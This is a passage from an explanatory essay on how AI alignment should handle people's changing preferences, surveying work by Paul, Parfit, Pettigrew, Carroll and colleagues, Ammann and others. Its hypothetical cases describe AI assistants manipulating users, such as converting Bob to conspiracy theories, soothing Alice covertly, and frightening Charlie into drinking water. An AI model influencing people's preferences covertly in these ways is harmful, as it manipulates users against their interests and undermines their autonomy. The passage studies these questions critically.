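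Better information may not be available in advance. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach us things we can't learn any other way, and also change what we care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts this choice with deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and how much you value staying dry. If you expect parenthood to change your values, you also have to decide which values to base the choice on.

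Someone without children can read every study of parenthood and still not know what being a parent is like. The only way to find out is to become one, which may change the person's preferences. So "fully informed preferences" could mean those of the well-read person without children or those of the same person as a parent, and the two may differ on whether to have a child.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that any definition of ideal conditions already contains a judgement about preferences. Most definitions ask for calm reflection and plenty of time, which favours the preferences people have when they are calm. But some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones.

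### Past and future selves

Perhaps no single set of preferences should decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues adapted the poet example from a book by Derek Parfit, who used a similar case to ask whether past desires still count. In Parfit's case, a young man wants above all to be a poet, whether or not the desire lasts, and later loses interest in poetry. Few people would think he should write poems for the sake of his younger self.

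Another of Parfit's cases supports the opposite conclusion. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. If he does ask her in middle age, she may well feel that she owes it to the young man to refuse.

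Alice is more like the nobleman than the poet, because she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. If she had merely liked salad when she signed up, the assistant would have far less reason to refuse her a burger now.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such decisions give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. A simple version for Bob shows how much depends on the weights. Let the original Bob have weight w and the conspiracy theorist he could become have weight 1 − w. They score a step of conspiracy theories at −100 and 100, so its weighted value is

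−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w.

If the assistant leaves Bob alone, the second Bob never exists and each step is worth 10, so converting him is better whenever w is below 0.45. Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves. An assistant choosing for Bob would need a source for w, and the two Bobs would probably give different values for it. The assistant would also have to assume that their scores are on the same scale.

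### When every possible self agrees

A requirement of unanimity needs no weights and no common scale. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when every step is scored using preferences θ, and Θ contains all the preferences the person could come to have under some policy. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every θ in Θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one θ without being worse according to another.

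In one example of a good result, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant can encourage either career or do nothing. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the assistant encouraged, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, even though this can change what Taylor wants, which the constrained objective forbids.

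With Bob, the same rule allows nothing. Suppose the assistant shows him conspiracy theories on k of H steps. The original Bob scores this at

−100k + 10(H − k) = 10H − 110k,

which is less than the 10H he gives to inaction whenever k is at least 1. The converted Bob would much prefer the conspiracy theories, but the original Bob's objection is enough to exclude them. Inaction always passes, because it is exactly as good as itself.

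Bob's veto seems right, but the rule also gives one to every other reachable self. A maths tutor could presumably, if it tried, turn a pupil into someone who thinks all study is a waste of time. That possible pupil would object to every lesson, even though the tutor doesn't intend to create them. A more persuasive system can reach more sets of preferences, so it has more possible objectors to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in most real settings. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

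Unanimity can also permit too much. Charlie's assistant gets him to drink two units of water instead of one by frightening him about dehydration. All his possible selves would rather he drank two, so the policy passes. The anxious Charlie's reward function includes a large penalty for his anxiety, but the penalty is the same whether he drinks one unit or two. It therefore cancels out of the comparison, and making him anxious doesn't count against the policy.

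### The same numbers, the opposite verdict

Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with different characters. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will object.

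| Whose preferences | Leave the person alone | Influence the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob, energetic Diana | −100 | 100 |

The two cases have the same rewards, the same actions and the same rules for how preferences change. Yet many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and the trainer to get Diana off the couch. An objective that depends only on the mathematics must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. Under the initial, natural-shift, constrained and unanimity objectives, the agent leaves both people alone. Under the real-time objective, it influences both over three or more steps.

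Some people will disagree about Diana, since she may have just worked a double shift and know what she needs. Carroll and colleagues themselves mark the nudge as hard to assess, because ignoring her objection may be paternalistic. Their argument requires only that the right answers could differ.

One could object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Bob ends up with false beliefs, and Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knew she would resist. A fuller model could include these facts and treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the model being incomplete, but doubt that anyone could identify and measure everything relevant.

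That seems fair, and it means the result mainly limits what designers can put into the mathematics. Formal analysis can still show what an agent would do under a given objective, but someone has to supply the information that separates Bob from Diana. The makers of a fitness app may be able to do this by choosing an objective that suits exercise, but a general assistant might face both kinds of case, so an objective suited to one may not be enough.

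### Asking people how they want to change

The person affected could supply some of that information. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two relevant kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone has racist instincts and wishes they didn't. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. For example, someone might be happy to become an early riser through practice, but not through a drug slipped into their coffee.

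This approach handles Diana's case well. If she told the trainer last week to ignore her complaints, the trainer has her permission to do so, and if she told it never to nag, it should leave her alone. The approach can also allow deep changes that a baseline would rule out, such as a smoker losing the craving for cigarettes.

Designers could formalize preferences about preference changes by letting the reward function take the next preferences as an input, as in R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′). The original Bob could then assign a large penalty to his conversion, but the converted Bob could assign an equally large penalty to being cured. The two would disagree about preference changes as well as content, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

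Someone can also acquire meta-preferences through the influence in question. A devoted cult member may want the cult's help in becoming more devoted. A gay man in a hostile community may wish he were straight and ask an assistant to help him change. Elster's worry about adaptive preferences applies to this wish too. Franklin and colleagues write that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they give no rule for weighing the two.

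Kanwal and Tran use the word "meta-preferences" for limits that designers impose on a system, which need not be the user's own wishes. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that people approve of what happened when they judge it by their final preferences. Bob would meet this requirement because he would approve once converted. Another limit would probably protect him, because it forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. But it wouldn't stop a propagandist who used only songs, flags and parades, and made no factual claims.

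### How the change came about

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a preference change depends on how it happens, not on the values that result. In one of her examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, after joining a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members.

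Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so a test based only on final preferences can't distinguish their cases. Ammann distinguishes them by how far each person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have gone home at any time. Ammann also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it. Finley didn't seek this out, and a company's wish for revenue helped shape the feed, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

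A critic of her account pointed out that the ability to stop can't be strictly necessary, using the example of a bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. If you would approve of crossing both now and after careful reflection, the crossing seems acceptable even though you can't turn back. Another critic noted that a patient may freely take an antidepressant without knowing that it will cause them a serious illness. Voluntary choice isn't enough in that case.

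Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes block good outcomes, because she expects worse outcomes without it. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow take part in the process and back out.

Accounts of manipulation also provide a way to judge the process by which preferences change. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, compare these accounts on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They propose calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This definition leaves out harm, so it can be applied without first deciding which preferences are good for people.

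The definition fits the assistant that learned to soothe Alice, assuming it hid what it was doing. But parents who blend vegetables into a sauce until their child likes the taste also act covertly and on purpose, and few people would object. A betting company might announce that it wants its customers to love gambling, and still do them serious harm. The definition also misses side effects, including Derek's misery as a poet.

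Franklin and colleagues review related advice from behavioural science. One view is that influence is manipulative if it bypasses people's capacity for reflective choice. Another is that "sludge", such as making a subscription needlessly slow to cancel, is unacceptable. An outsider can apply these tests more easily than one that requires knowing what a user would want after perfect reflection. For example, an auditor can count the steps in a cancellation form.

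Designers can judge the process that changed someone's preferences only if they know what that process was. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices drift over time. They may have stopped considering all the information, in which case designers may prefer their earlier answers, or they may have gradually worked out what they think, in which case the later answers are better. The same drift fits both explanations. The paper suggests reweighting people's answers when a change is legitimate and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers vary at random, but a designer must know the mechanism to choose between them.

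### Roles in place of preferences

The most radical response is that preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that alignment should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. This makes it unclear what aligning a system with a person means.

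One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant, regardless of what its user wants at a given moment.

Roles can explain many of the judgements that the other tests get wrong. A therapist may try to change a client's wish to drink, but not the client's vote. A teacher may try to make pupils love mathematics, but not make them dependent on the teacher. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging reluctant people to exercise, while an assistant's job does not include converting people to conspiracy theories, so roles distinguish Diana's case from Bob's without any change to their numbers.

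A defender of reward functions can reply that they are flexible enough to express such standards. Carroll and colleagues point out that a reward function defined over the whole history can encode obedience to a norm, though it may not be the best way to write the norm down. This is compatible with the position of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who mainly object to taking the standard from one person's preferences. A designer could take the standard from a role instead and still use a reward function to train the system.

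A harder objection is that the role can settle which changes of preference are acceptable only if people agree on what the role allows. People have argued for centuries about how far teachers should shape their pupils' values, and nobody has much experience with an assistant that talks to the same person every day for ten years. Negotiators who disagree about Diana's case will also disagree about what a good trainer should do.

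One argument for roles is that people help each other without a theory of changing selves. A friend who had promised to help Alice eat better, for example, would probably argue with her about the burger for a minute and then let her have it. Carroll and colleagues are therefore cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could also learn to make acceptable trade-offs, even if there is no best one.

But AI systems can change norms as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could also describe a whole society whose combined preferences shift over time. If millions of people use assistants that soothe them, they may come to think that a good assistant soothes, and say so when asked to help negotiate the standard. The companies that run the assistants will also take part in that negotiation, and some of them earn more when users stay longer.
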